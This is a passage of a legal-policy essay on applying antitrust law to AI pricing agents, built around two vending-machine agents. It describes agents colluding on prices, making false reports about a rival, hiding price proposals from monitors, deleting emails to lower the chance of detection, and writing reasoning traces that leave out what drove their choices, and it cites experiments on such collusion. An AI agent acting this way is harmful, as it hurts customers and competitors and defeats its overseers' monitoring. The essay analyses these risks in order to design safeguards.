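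That method misses rivals that haven't entered the market yet. If A signs a ten-year lease on every free power outlet in the building, B isn't affected, but C, a later entrant, can't get in. Microsoft was worried about Java and web browsers before either could replace Windows, and the appeals court held that section 2 protects such early threats. The developer should therefore add newcomers to the rerun on a schedule that A's actions can't change.

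Outside a simulation, nobody can rerun the market, so someone has to estimate how many bottles B would have sold without the change. As with proposed agreements, a separate model with no stake in A's profit should make this estimate. It could use the prices and sales recorded before the change. The estimate will be rough and will get less accurate over time, since after a year B might have improved its machine or left the market anyway.

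### What the agent could hide

An agent could still make an exclusionary plan look profitable by exaggerating its other benefits. It might call the $1.30 price an introductory offer and claim that people who try the machine will come back. At a margin of 30 cents, A would have to sell 8,200 extra bottles to recover $2,460, or more than 22 a day for a year, with B still charging $1.80 next door. A reviewer could see that this is unlikely for a site that sells 100 bottles a day. The same claim would be more believable for a three-day offer, which costs A only $123.

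An agent that is allowed to sell expiring stock below cost could also hide exclusionary pricing by ordering too much milk every week and selling the surplus for $1. The reviewer should treat the order and the sale as one plan, because A could have avoided the cost of the surplus by ordering less.

The agent could also combine a harmful act with a profitable one. If it buys the better machine and reports a false leak in the same week, the plan as a whole easily passes the no-economic-sense test. The developer should remove each part in turn and recalculate *N*. Without the false report, A's profit with B still there is a cent higher, so the report could benefit A only by removing B.

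But a penalty of one cent won't reliably change an agent's behavior, and any error in estimating B's sales could hide it. For acts this cheap, the developer needs flat bans. The agent must not make false statements about a rival, tamper with its equipment or accounts, or pay anyone else to do so, whatever the estimated profit.

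## Intent: what a firm, a prompt and a reasoning trace can show

A developer could try to cover the price cut, the false leak report and the unplugged machine with one short instruction not to try to drive out a rival. American courts have dealt with intent for more than a century. They require proof of it in some antitrust cases and refuse to consider it in others, partly because a manager's motives are hard to establish. An agent's motives might seem easier to establish because the agent leaves a reasoning trace.

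### Offenses that require intent

Attempted monopolization is the main single-firm offense that requires intent. In *Spectrum Sports, Inc. v. McQuillan* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court said the firm must have engaged in predatory or anticompetitive conduct, with a specific intent to monopolize and a dangerous probability of achieving monopoly power.

Shirley and Larry McQuillan distributed products made of sorbothane, a shock-absorbing material. The manufacturer wanted them to give up the athletic part of their business. The son of the manufacturer's head co-owned Spectrum, another distributor, and told Shirley McQuillan that she would be "looking for work" if they didn't reach a deal. The couple refused, the manufacturer stopped filling their orders, and their business failed. A jury awarded them $1.74 million, which the trial court tripled. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment because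 the jury had been allowed to infer the intent to monopolize and the danger of monopoly from the unfair conduct alone, without proof of what the market was.

If a shop across the street would stop A from raising its price later, A's agent could write "I will drive B out" and cut the price to $1.30 without A attempting to monopolize.

The U.S. Department of Justice defines specific intent in its 2008 report as an intent to destroy competition or build a monopoly, and notes that an intent to compete vigorously isn't enough. It also quotes a treatise that would treat the use of prohibited means as sufficient proof of intent. On that view the intent element adds almost nothing, because any firm that used prohibited means would automatically satisfy it, and other firms would escape liability whatever their intent.

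Criminal cases also require intent. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), makers of gypsum board had contacted one another to check the prices they were offering customers. The trial judge let the jury presume wrongful intent from an effect on prices. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury must find intent from the evidence. But the prosecutor doesn't have to show that the defendant's goal was to harm competition. The Court said it can be enough that the defendant knew anticompetitive effects would probably follow, if they did follow. Before this ruling, courts had not traditionally required proof of intent under section 1, according to *Mens Rea and Felony Violations Under The Sherman Act*.

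In price-fixing cases, the intent to join the agreement is enough. In *United States of America v. Thomas J. Gillen* (1979), the trial court found that the defendant had knowingly taken part in a price-fixing conspiracy. He argued on appeal that *Gypsum* required more, but the Third Circuit upheld his conviction. An agent that accepts a $2.10 price floor "to keep both businesses healthy" has therefore formed the relevant intent, whatever its motive.

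### Purpose as a clue to effects

Courts also use intent to predict what an agreement will do. In *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918), a grain exchange had fixed the price its members could pay for certain grain outside trading hours. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule. It said that good intentions don't save a harmful restraint, but that knowing why firms adopted a restraint can help a court predict its effects. In *Broadcast Music*, the Court considered the purpose of the songwriters' license for the same reason, "because it tends to show effect".

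Suppose A's agent writes one of two notes before cutting its price to $1.30. One reads, "Time to crush B." The other reads, "B can't last 60 days at this price, and nobody can replace it before spring, so I can charge $2.50 all winter." The first note shows only hostility. The second contains a forecast that a reviewer can check by looking at B's finances and asking the building manager about new vendors.

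### The egg seller's threat

Most evidence of intent is closer to the first note. The best-known argument for ignoring it is in Judge Frank Easterbrook's opinion in *A.A. Poultry Farms, Inc. v. Rose Acre Farms, Inc.* (7th Cir. 1989). Rose Acre produced about 1% of the country's eggs. It had automated its farms, more than doubled its flock in five years and won supermarket contracts by offering surplus eggs at a discount. Its president told a competitor, "We are going to run you out of the egg business." Seven rivals sued, and a jury awarded them $9.3 million, which would have tripled to $27.9 million. The trial judge threw out the verdict, and the appeals court agreed.

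Easterbrook reasoned that every firm wants as much business as it can get, and that the firms that cut prices most also hurt their rivals most. A wish to ruin a rival is therefore as common among good competitors as among predators. Even a vicious intent cannot harm competition if the firm has no way to recover its losses later, and Rose Acre had no way because other egg producers were expanding too.

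Easterbrook also thought jurors would misread the evidence. Rose Acre's treasurer had testified that its costs had nothing to do with its selling prices, and the rivals treated this as an admission of predatory pricing. Easterbrook took it as evidence against predation, because a firm in a competitive market has to charge the going price whatever its costs, while a predator watches its costs closely to see how much it can afford to lose.

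The court held that in predatory pricing cases under the Sherman Act, intent does not establish liability or support inferring it. It acknowledged that some other appeals courts disagreed. It also accepted that intent might occasionally clarify ambiguous economic evidence, but thought searching for those rare cases would cost too much and cause too many mistakes.

*Predatory Pricing and the Meaning of Intent* (1993) agrees that an intent to harm rivals looks the same as an intent to compete, but observes that the court's holding went further. Easterbrook's first argument rules out the note about crushing B as evidence, but it is much weaker against the note about charging $2.50 all winter, because most competitors don't plan to raise prices after a rival leaves.

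His worry about lawyers searching through records applies even more to agents. An agent that makes 20 decisions a day writes 7,300 reasoning traces a year. If one in a thousand contains a boast about beating B, a lawyer will find about seven. If the deployer runs the agent at 10,000 sites, the lawyer can choose from about 73,000 boasts.

European law relies less on intent. The EU's Court of Justice has treated abuse of a dominant position as an objective concept since *Hoffmann-La Roche* (1979), so the European Commission doesn't have to prove that a firm meant to harm competition, although evidence of intent can support its case. But purpose determines whether a price between average variable cost and average total cost is abusive. If A is dominant, pays $1.50 a bottle and $5 a day in rent, and sells 100 bottles a day, that range is $1.50 to $1.55.

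### Prompts, rewards and patterns of choice

Some older AI programs stored their goals and plans explicitly, so an inspector could look them up. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out that agents trained by machine learning have no such explicit record, which makes their intentions much harder to determine. For a commercial agent, an investigator might instead examine the deployer's prompt, the training objective, the agent's pattern of choices or its reasoning trace.

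The prompt is good evidence of the deployer's intent. "Get B out of the building" would be as damaging as a manager's memo with the same words. But most deployers will ask only for profit, which shows no more than an ordinary wish for more business. A prompt is also weak evidence of what the agent will do. An instruction to avoid collusion would make the deployer look careful, but *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports tests in which a small DeepSeek model charged an average of $1.67 when told to maximize profit and $1.90 when also told to avoid collusion. The competitive price was $1.47.

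The training objective shows what the developer rewarded. A developer that rewards profit alone also rewards driving B out, perhaps without meaning to. But a developer that finds in testing that the reward produces cartels, and sells the agent anyway, knows the probable consequences. That is close to the state of mind that *Gypsum* described.

A tester can study an agent's purpose through its pattern of choices, without reading anything it writes. *How to Count AIs* (2026) says that an AI agent "wants" something only in the behaviorist sense that it acts in complex ways that tend to bring about a particular result. A tester can look for such a tendency by changing one fact between two runs. In the first run, the tester tells A's agent that nobody can replace B. In the second, the tester tells it that C will install a machine the morning after B leaves. If the agent charges $1.30 only in the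 first run, it was probably cutting the price to earn a monopoly profit later.

The test shows purpose, but not whether the conduct is harmful. A's agent might order a larger machine only if it expects to win all of B's customers with better service. That purchase also depends on B losing business, but buyers would benefit.

### The argument for reading the trace

The case for treating reasoning traces as evidence of intent has four premises.

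1. The trace can be recorded cheaply. A manager may never write down the reason for a price, but a language model's reasoning is already text. This helps only if the model's developer gives the deployer access to the full text and the deployer keeps it.

2. The agent writes the trace before it acts. A manager who explains a price cut in court has had months to think of a respectable reason.

3. The trace sometimes mentions the law. Fable 5, for instance, called price fixing illegal and later considered a price agreement that could pass as something else. Few managers would put that in an email.

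4. The trace describes what led to the act.

The fourth premise is the doubtful one. When Fish and colleagues swapped in reasoning that warned of a price war, the agent raised its price. This supports the premise by showing that the text can influence the price, but the text could still leave out other influences. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, cite earlier research in which models that had used a hint to answer a question mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

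### Nine models and their explanations

Lee and Park argue that monitoring reasoning traces isn't a sufficient safeguard against collusion on its own. They had nine language models set prices for 300 rounds against copies of themselves in markets with two sellers, and eight of the models also did this in markets with three. The models received the previous prices and their own total profit, and had to reason step by step before choosing a price.

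The researchers measured two kinds of honesty in the two-seller markets. For the first, another language model listed the causal claims in each trace, such as "my rival's price affects my profit". The researchers then used statistical tests to find which of the quantities in these claims helped predict the others. The resulting structural score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the claims match the test results.

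For the second, they sorted the traces into competitive, cooperative and neutral by their wording. They sorted the prices into the same three categories by whether a seller charged less than, more than or about the same as its rival's last price. The intent gap also runs from 0 to 1, and is 0 when the traces and the prices have the same proportion of each label.

| Model | Profit-gain index | Structural score | Intent gap |
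|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

Sonnet 4.5 earned almost the full monopoly profit and had one of the lowest structural scores. GPT-5 had the highest structural score but still earned well above the competitive profit. With three sellers, both models' profits fell but stayed above the competitive level, at 0.36 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.27 for GPT-5.

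Lee and Park report a rank correlation of −0.30 between profit and structural score in the two-seller markets, but the averages in the table give +0.50. With only nine models, neither figure is reliably different from zero, so an auditor couldn't find the colluding sellers by looking for models that explain themselves badly.

The intent gap suggests a more hopeful conclusion, because the four models that earned more than the competitive profit also have the four smallest gaps. When the Claude models wrote that they intended to cooperate, they set prices accordingly, and Lee and Park accept that a regulator could identify the models' coordination from their reasoning alone. Mistral 7B is a harder case because it earned slightly more than the competitive profit without using any cooperative language.

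Both measures also work less well on a stable cartel. The statistical tests can detect one price influencing another only if prices move. In a typical three-seller game, Sonnet 4.5's prices settled near the monopoly level within 20 rounds and stayed there. Its low structural score may therefore reflect steady prices more than false explanations. The intent measure counts a price equal to the rival's as neutral, so two sellers that both stay at the monopoly price would look neutral.

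The experiment shows that honest explanations and high prices can occur together. Lee and Park didn't test whether a monitor could identify the colluding sellers by reading their traces, so the experiment doesn't rule out detecting collusion this way. The certification paper had other language models judge the traces directly, and its results give stronger reason to doubt that this works.

A trace is therefore more useful for starting an investigation than for ending one. If A's agent writes that it can charge $2.50 once B has gone, the deployer should stop the price cut and investigate. If the agent writes only about attracting new customers, the deployer still has to check the price against A's costs. Penalizing stated motives may change what an agent states more than what it does, so a developer should penalize acts instead.

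### Objective standards for risky agents

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that people could escape liability that depends on intent by giving the work to a program that has no intentions. They would avoid searching for an agent's real intentions. The law could instead presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. It could also require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the program, even where a human actor would be liable only for acting knowingly or recklessly.

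One argument is that the law requires a guilty mind partly to protect people's liberty and to avoid scaring them away from useful acts, but a program has no liberty to protect and isn't scared by the threat of liability. This argument has been applied to defamation and copyright.

The argument for presuming intent is less convincing in antitrust, because the presumption could still deter the program's owner from competing. A's owner can foresee that a better vending machine will take most of B's customers. If the law presumed that A's agent intended this, and treated the intent as wrongful, the owner would tell the agent not to buy the machine, and customers would lose the benefit. The presumption is safe only alongside a separate rule about which acts are wrongful. The ban on price fixing is such a rule, so presuming intent would do little harm there.

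Ayres and Balkin describe how people can be liable for what an agent does on their behalf, for training or supervising it carelessly, and for offering others a program that creates foreseeable risks. If A's and B's agents agree on $2.10, A's owner could be liable on the first ground. If the owner had ignored a week of alerts about emails to B, the second would apply too. The vendor that supplied the agent could be liable on the third.

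For copyright, they suggest a defense for companies that take reasonable steps to prevent infringement. An antitrust version could protect a deployer that had tested its agent and blocked messages to competitors about prices. A complete defense would leave customers to bear the cost of any collusion that still occurred, so a better version would spare the deployer a fine but require it to repay the extra 30 cents a bottle.

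### The owner who foresaw nothing

Suppose A's owner tells the agent to maximize profit and obey the law, then goes on vacation. A's agent agrees with B's agent to charge $2.10. The owner didn't want the agreement or know about it.

If a human employee had done this, the owner's company would probably be liable. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a hotel's purchasing agent threatened to stop buying from a supplier that hadn't contributed to a fund for attracting conventions. The Ninth Circuit upheld the company's antitrust conviction even though his managers had told him to stay out of the scheme. A line in the prompt forbidding collusion would be a weak defense for the same reason.

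An AI agent isn't an employee, so a court would have to extend the rule. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that the law already has the means to do so. In their view, legal intent has never simply meant what somebody was thinking. Courts convict corporations, which have no minds, and agency law binds people even to acts of their agents that they neither foresaw nor wanted. American statutes also recognize contracts that "electronic agents" make without human review, and the decision to use the system for transactions supplies the necessary intent.

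That last point partly answers the doubt about whether two agents can form an agreement for their owners. If A's agent orders 500 bottles from a supplier by email, A has to pay for them. A's owner can't easily accept that order as binding and then claim that the agent's email to B about prices had nothing to do with the company. But the contract statutes exist to make trade reliable, and a court may hesitate to use them to convict someone of a felony.

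The owner's personal guilt is a separate matter, and under *Gypsum*, an owner who knew nothing lacks the intent that a criminal conviction requires. That changes if the owner returns on Monday, reads the emails and leaves the $2.10 price in place. A rule based only on knowledge would reward owners who never look, so liability should also depend on whether a reasonable owner would have checked.

Owners will often say that they couldn't have foreseen what the agent did. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) questions whether a foreseeability requirement suits agents whose behavior is highly unpredictable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about personal injury law, argues that developers shouldn't escape responsibility just because the exact path to the harm was new or obscure. The same reasoning applies to collusion. A's owner may not have expected the agent to hide a price proposal in a message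 about a shared power outlet, but price fixing itself was already foreseeable from Andon Labs' cartels.

The agent's developer can test it far more thoroughly than the owner of one vending machine. *Governing AI Agents* raises the possibility of holding agents built for a specific field to a higher standard than general-purpose ones. A product sold as a pricing agent would then need more antitrust testing than a general assistant used for pricing. But the article warns that well-funded companies might leave specialized agents to smaller firms that make less reliable ones. Making the deployer liable as well would reduce that risk, since careful buyers would have a reason to avoid cheap, untested agents.

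### "Do not intend to exclude"

The effect of the short instruction depends on what "intend" means. If it covers everything A's agent foresees, the agent can't buy the better machine, because it knows that B will lose customers. If it covers only what the agent wants, the agent can charge $1.30 as long as it wants the new customers and merely expects B to leave.

A third meaning of intent works better. The agent intends to exclude B when it would choose the act only if B left or competed less. The score that assumes B stayed already tests for this, so nobody has to find out what the agent wanted.

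Rules on acts also cover unintended harm. If A's agent misreads a photograph and reports a leak that doesn't exist, B may lose the site even though the agent had no plan to exclude B. The rule about reporting only what the evidence supports covers both careless and dishonest reports.

Purpose still matters for acts that no rule lists. Suppose A's agent buys a supplier's entire August stock so that B's machine will stand empty. The agent hasn't lied, touched any equipment or sold anything below cost. The developer could tell the agent to stop and ask a person whenever a plan is profitable only because a rival can't serve its customers. Some agents will fail to recognize such a plan or will describe it as something else, so this instruction can supplement the rules on acts but not replace them.

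## What antitrust law takes for granted and what it leaves out

If a developer trained A's agent to obey antitrust law perfectly and gave it no other rules, the agent would never agree on a price with B, but it might still cheat its suppliers. If the agent instead learned that obeying the law meant only avoiding fines larger than a scheme's profit, it might fix prices too.

Judges developed antitrust tests for companies run by people. They could assume that most companies are too small to control a market, that rivals have different owners, that managers fear fines and prison, and that everyone wants profit. They could also leave fraud and dangerous products to other laws. Some of these assumptions fit AI agents badly.

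### Many small sellers doing the same thing

The Sherman Act covers a single firm's conduct only when it threatens to create a monopoly. In *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that this leaves a "gap", because one firm can sometimes restrain trade as much as two firms acting by agreement.

The gap does little harm as long as small firms behave differently from one another. Suppose instead that 200 vending operators in a city have one site each and all use copies of the same agent. The agent has learned to cut its price to $1.30 whenever a new machine appears and to keep it there until the newcomer leaves. C wants to enter the business and needs 20 sites to pay for a delivery truck. Wherever C installs a machine, the price drops below the $1.50 C pays for a bottle, so C gives up.

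One operator couldn't scare C away from the city, because C would just try another site, but all 200 together can. None of them has monopoly power or has agreed to anything with the others, so neither section of the Sherman Act applies. If one company owned all 200 sites and did the same thing, a court might well find predatory pricing.

Shared mistakes add up in the same way. Crane (2024), in *Antitrust After the Coming Wave*, cites research on "algorithmic monoculture", in which systems built on the same data or models produce the same results and the same errors. If all 200 agents misread a late delivery as a sign of bankruptcy and cancel their orders, the supplier loses sales of 10,000 bottles a day, as much as it would lose if the operators had organized an illegal boycott.

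European law deals with part of this problem. In *Delimitis* (1991), a case about exclusive contracts between breweries and pubs, the EU's Court of Justice told national courts to consider the combined effect of all such contracts in the market. But a brewery's own contracts are illegal only if they contribute significantly to keeping newcomers out. A brewery that has contracts with only a handful of pubs would therefore not be breaking the law, and neither would any of the 200 operators.

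A developer could close the gap by judging each act as if one firm ran every copy of the agent. The developer shouldn't have the copies take turns, for example by letting only every third operator fight a newcomer, because it would then be arranging how competitors treat that newcomer. It can avoid this by using a fixed rule that each copy follows on its own.

### Agents with one owner

*Copperweld* is better known for its ruling on what counts as two firms. Copperweld had bought Regal, a maker of steel tubing. Regal's former president set up a competitor, Independence Tube, and ordered a tubing mill from a company called Yoder. Copperweld sent Yoder a warning letter, Yoder canceled the order two days later, and Independence opened nine months late. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired, and awarded about $2.5 million, which the trial court tripled.

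The Supreme Court reversed the judgment and held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary can't conspire with each other under section 1, because they have the same interests. It compared them to a team of horses with a single driver. The Court also thought that punishing a company for coordinating its own "autonomous units" would discourage companies from delegating decisions.

A company with 50 vending machines may therefore run 50 agents and let them email each other to share their costs, plan prices together and divide up customers. If the machines had 50 different owners, the same emails would be evidence of a felony. An agent needs to know who owns the other machines to tell the two cases apart, because the emails could be identical.

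This also matters for training, because an agent that has spent months coordinating with its owner's other agents has practiced what it must not do with a competitor's agent. The deployer could give it a list of businesses under the same ownership and tell it to treat everyone else as a competitor. The Supreme Court ruled only on wholly owned subsidiaries, so a partly owned business shouldn't go on the list without a lawyer's approval. If the owner agrees to buy a competitor, that competitor shouldn't go on the list until the sale closes.

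Customers may not know about common ownership either. A could put a second machine at its site under another brand and charge $2.50 at both. People who compared the two prices would think they had compared competing sellers.

The Supreme Court answered such worries by pointing to other rules that limit what one company can do. The government can challenge the purchase of a competitor, and section 2 and the *Federal Trade Commission Act* still apply afterward. Those rules matter when a large company buys its main rival, but they are unlikely to stop one operator from running two machines under different names.

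### When a fine is only a cost

At $2.10 a bottle, each operator makes $24 a day instead of $15, so about three years of price fixing would earn A an extra $10,000. Let *G* be that gain and *p* the chance that A gets caught. The scheme stops paying only when the penalty reaches

*G* / *p*

If A gains $10,000 and has a 20% chance of getting caught, the penalty has to be $10,000 / 0.2, or $50,000, to offset the gain on average. It has to be much larger than the gain because A keeps the money four times out of five.

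Crane cites studies estimating that enforcers detect fewer than 20% of cartels. If they detected only 10%, the penalty would have to be $100,000.

American law lets customers sue a cartel for three times what they overpaid. A overcharges by 30 cents on each of the 40 bottles it sells a day, so its customers overpay by about $13,300 over the three years. Triple damages would be about $40,000, and a 20% chance of paying them costs A only $8,000 on average. If A had to compensate only its own customers, it would still profit on average. Fines add to the risk, as does prison, though only for people.

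An agent that thinks this way also has a reason to hide what it does. If the penalty is $50,000, cutting the chance of detection from 20% to 5% saves $7,500 on average. The agent could justify spending up to that much on deleting emails or passing messages through a supplier. A higher fine deters more price fixing, but it also makes hiding more valuable. If A's whole business is worth $20,000, raising the fine above that amount doesn't deter A any further.

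The agent may also underestimate the risk of getting caught by considering only its own deployment. Suppose ten pairs of operators run copies of the same agent, every pair fixes prices, and each pair has an independent 20% chance of getting caught. The chance that investigators catch at least one pair is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and they would then have good reason to examine the other nine. A copy that considers only the 20% risk to its own deployer overlooks the developer's 89% risk of discovery.

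An agent that weighed the expected gains and penalties more accurately would still fix prices whenever doing so was profitable. But Congress made price fixing a felony, so a fine is a punishment, not a fee for permission. Other payments are fees of that kind. For example, if A's lease lets either party leave early for $500, A can pay and leave without wronging anyone. The agent has to distinguish such fees from penalties.

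The agent may also need to estimate the chance that an arrangement is illegal, since the law on many joint projects is uncertain, and it should ask a person when that chance is substantial. But it should never consider the chance of getting caught.

### Agents that pursue something other than profit

Courts rely on the assumption that firms want profit when they decide what probably happened. In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), American television makers accused their Japanese rivals of conspiring to sell at a loss for years to drive them out. The Supreme Court treated the lack of any realistic prospect of profit as strong evidence that no conspiracy existed. Francis points to scholars who think the Japanese companies may have cared more about growth than profit.

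Companies also give up profit to express their values, to increase something else, such as market share, or by mistake. Francis's examples include hospitals that buy a competitor and end some of its services for religious reasons. He argues that such conduct can hurt customers just as much as conduct aimed at profit.

Commercial agents can depart from profit in similar ways. Some Vending-Bench Arena games used a prompt stating that only the most profitable agents would continue, which rewards an agent for its rank. Suppose an act costs agent A $2 and its rival B $10. A loses $2 but gains $8 relative to B. A court that expected A to seek profit would struggle to explain the act. If the act were a price cut with no prospect of recouping the loss, A would win under *Brooke Group*.

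Pricing mistakes can also harm customers. Some of the Gemini sellers in Lee's pricing experiment kept charging a price so high that they earned less than half the competitive profit. If customers sued real companies for conspiring to charge such a price, the companies could argue that no sensible firm would have joined the conspiracy, even though the customers had overpaid.

Francis would let plaintiffs choose whether to rely on the assumption that firms seek profit or to prove that a firm had another goal. Under a limit he calls the Spear-Tip Rule, the harm must come from weakening rivals' ability or incentive to compete, in a way that adds to someone's power over prices. Raising prices out of spite hurts a supplier's customers but doesn't violate antitrust law.

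He wouldn't normally give defendants the same choice. His example is Discount Dave, a chief executive who wants to buy a rival and sincerely promises to keep prices low. Dave might change his mind or lose his job, and every defendant would make the same promise if courts accepted it.

The argument is even stronger when the promise is a line in a prompt. Suppose A wants to buy B's business and offers, as reassurance, to tell its agent never to charge more than $1.80. A's owner could delete that line in a minute.

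### Does AI weaken the case for competition?

Crane argues that antitrust rests on four assumptions: competitive markets reveal what people want and who can produce it most efficiently, competition gives firms a reason to serve customers well, industries don't have to end up dominated by a few giant firms, and courts can prevent collusion and exclusion. He expects AI, robotics and other technologies to undermine all four over years or decades.

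Disney, for example, used infrared cameras in a 400-seat test theater to record how audiences' faces changed during a film. It could learn what people enjoyed without looking at ticket sales. Crane thinks such systems may eventually measure demand better than prices do. He also expects AI to give very large firms an advantage, because a system improves as it collects more data, and one that is good at one task may be good at many others.

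If he is right about size, antitrust law would leave an agent with few rules to follow. Under *Copperweld*, a company that owned every vending machine in the country could let all its agents share prices. It could also lawfully charge a monopoly price if it had won its position with better machines.

Crane's example of undetectable exclusion is an ice cream machine on a beach. Its owner tells it to maximize profit but never to charge less than its marginal cost, the cost of making one more ice cream. The machine learns to cut its price to just above that cost whenever other vendors appear, and they stop coming. Crane doubts that a court could call this predatory, since the machine never sells at a loss and nobody can follow how it chose its prices.

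He sees a general reversal from human managers, whose goals are hidden but whose steps are visible, to AI systems, whose goals are written down but whose steps are hard to understand. He therefore expects regulators to control the goal, for instance by requiring a system to maximize social welfare and divide the gains among the people the firm affects.

This fits a simple pricing program better than a language model. In Lee's games, sellers given the same task earned anywhere from slightly below the competitive profit to most of the way to a monopoly's, depending on the model. Their instructions wouldn't have been enough to predict these differences. Crane himself notes that knowing a system's goal doesn't make its output easy to predict.

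When testers can't follow a system's steps, they can still learn a lot about it by changing one fact between runs, as they would with A's agent. If the ice cream machine cuts its price only when the other vendors can be scared away, it is probably trying to get rid of them.

Crane also considers making a giant firm compete with itself by telling the AI in each business unit to act as though that unit were the firm's only one. That would mean abandoning *Copperweld*, and he doubts it would work. The units might learn to collude. If one unit supplied another and each added its own monopoly markup, customers could pay more than they would to a single monopolist.

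### Harm that antitrust leaves to other laws

Besides deciding the conspiracy claim, the jury in *Copperweld* found that Copperweld had wrongly interfered with Independence's contract with Yoder, that Yoder had broken that contract, and that Regal had slandered Independence to a potential customer. The U.S. Supreme Court said its ruling would end triple damages for "state tort suits masquerading as antitrust actions". Copperweld's letter could therefore be wrongful without violating antitrust law.

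Most of what a vending agent could do wrong falls outside antitrust.

| What A's agent does | Why antitrust usually doesn't apply | Law that may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a quote to get cheaper bottles | The supplier loses money, but sellers still compete | Fraud |
| Stops paying rent halfway through a lease | The dispute is between A and the site owner | Contract |
| Sells spoiled milk | Customers can still buy from B | Food safety and product liability |
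| Stacks crates in front of a fire exit | The people at risk may be neither customers nor rivals | Fire codes and negligence |

Competition can make the last problem worse. If blocking the exit saves A $5 a day in storage, A can cut its price by 10 cents a bottle at its current sales. An agent that knew only antitrust law would notice only the lower price. B may then have to block another exit to match that price.

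### Asking the government to hurt a rival

American antitrust law also deliberately protects some conduct that would otherwise be exclusionary. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry, using material that appeared to come from independent groups. The Supreme Court held that the campaign didn't violate the Sherman Act, even if the railroads wanted to destroy the truckers as competitors. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), it extended this protection to lobbying executive officials. Lawyers call the protection the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine.

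Suppose A's agent asks the city to allow only one vending operator in each building. If the city agrees and chooses A, B has to leave and A can charge $2.50. The request is protected whatever A's motive, even if A makes it together with other operators. But a private agreement among them to divide up the buildings would be a crime.

Antitrust law's protection for petitioning the government doesn't cover shams. In 1993, the Supreme Court defined a sham lawsuit as one that no reasonable person could expect to win and that a firm brings to hurt a competitor through the litigation process rather than its outcome. A false leak report to a building manager gets no protection, because the manager isn't the government. A false report to a health inspector is less clear, since American courts disagree about how far the protection covers lies to officials.

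The Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects people's right to petition their government, and writing petitions used to take effort. An agent could file 500 differently worded objections to a competitor's permit overnight. Courts can treat a pattern of baseless filings as a sham, but the competitor would have to answer them first. A deployer doesn't have to let its agent use this right in full. It could require a person to approve anything the agent sends to the government, and forbid false statements in those filings as it does everywhere else.

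### When a restraint serves the public

Antitrust law can also forbid useful conduct. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from competing on price for projects. The Supreme Court called its argument that the ban protected public safety "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers couldn't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

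Francis agrees that the engineers deserved to lose, because banning price competition almost certainly did nothing for safety. But he thinks the Court may have gone too far if it meant that safer buildings could never count as a benefit. In another of his examples, airlines agree to use a cleaner, more expensive fuel, which raises fares. Good intentions alone wouldn't justify the agreement, but he would let the airlines argue that passengers value the cleaner fuel, that the agreement was reasonably necessary to provide it, and that the benefit outweighs the harm.

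AI companies faced this problem themselves in 2026. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on September 12 for the industry to slow AI development together, and that leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. Within a week, subscribers sued, claiming that the companies had made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions. The subscribers didn't object to each company slowing down on its own.

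In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (June 2026) warned that the features that would make a joint pause work, such as firm commitments and compliance checks, would also help prove that the companies had agreed. A law requiring companies to stop at certain danger levels would largely remove the problem, because companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring by doing so.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Most of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One expert mentioned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition.

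A commercial agent could also use the engineers' argument as a pretext. For example, A's agent could propose a minimum price of $2.10 so that both operators could afford to clean their machines.

### Adding other rules

Nobody proposes that an agent follow only antitrust law. Kolt and colleagues, for instance, want AI systems to follow the law in general, and regard even that as a minimum. A developer can close most of the gaps in the table by adding rules against fraud, broken promises and blocked fire exits.

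Adding other rules doesn't correct the assumptions in the antitrust tests. The 200 agents that keep C out of the city haven't lied to anyone or broken a contract. To stop them, the developer has to extend the antitrust rule itself to sellers that are too small for section 2. A rule against fraud also won't help if the agent treats the penalty as another cost.

Adding rules can also create conflicts between them. Suppose A's and B's agents both sell milk from a batch that is making people ill. A rule about protecting customers seems to require removing all of it from the site, but an agreement to stop selling a product can be an illegal limit on output. A's agent can avoid the conflict by acting without an agreement with B. It can remove its own milk, send B the batch number and the complaints, and report the batch to the health inspector. If B keeps selling the milk, the inspector can order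 it to stop.

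## Writing the tests into an agent and checking that they hold

A's owner could type "don't agree on prices with competitors" into the agent's prompt. The developer of the underlying model could publish the same rule, train the model on it, or run a separate program that reads the agent's messages before they go out. A regulator could require the agent to pass a test before it sets prices. Each option suits some rules better than others, and several have failed in experiments.

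### The deployer's prompt

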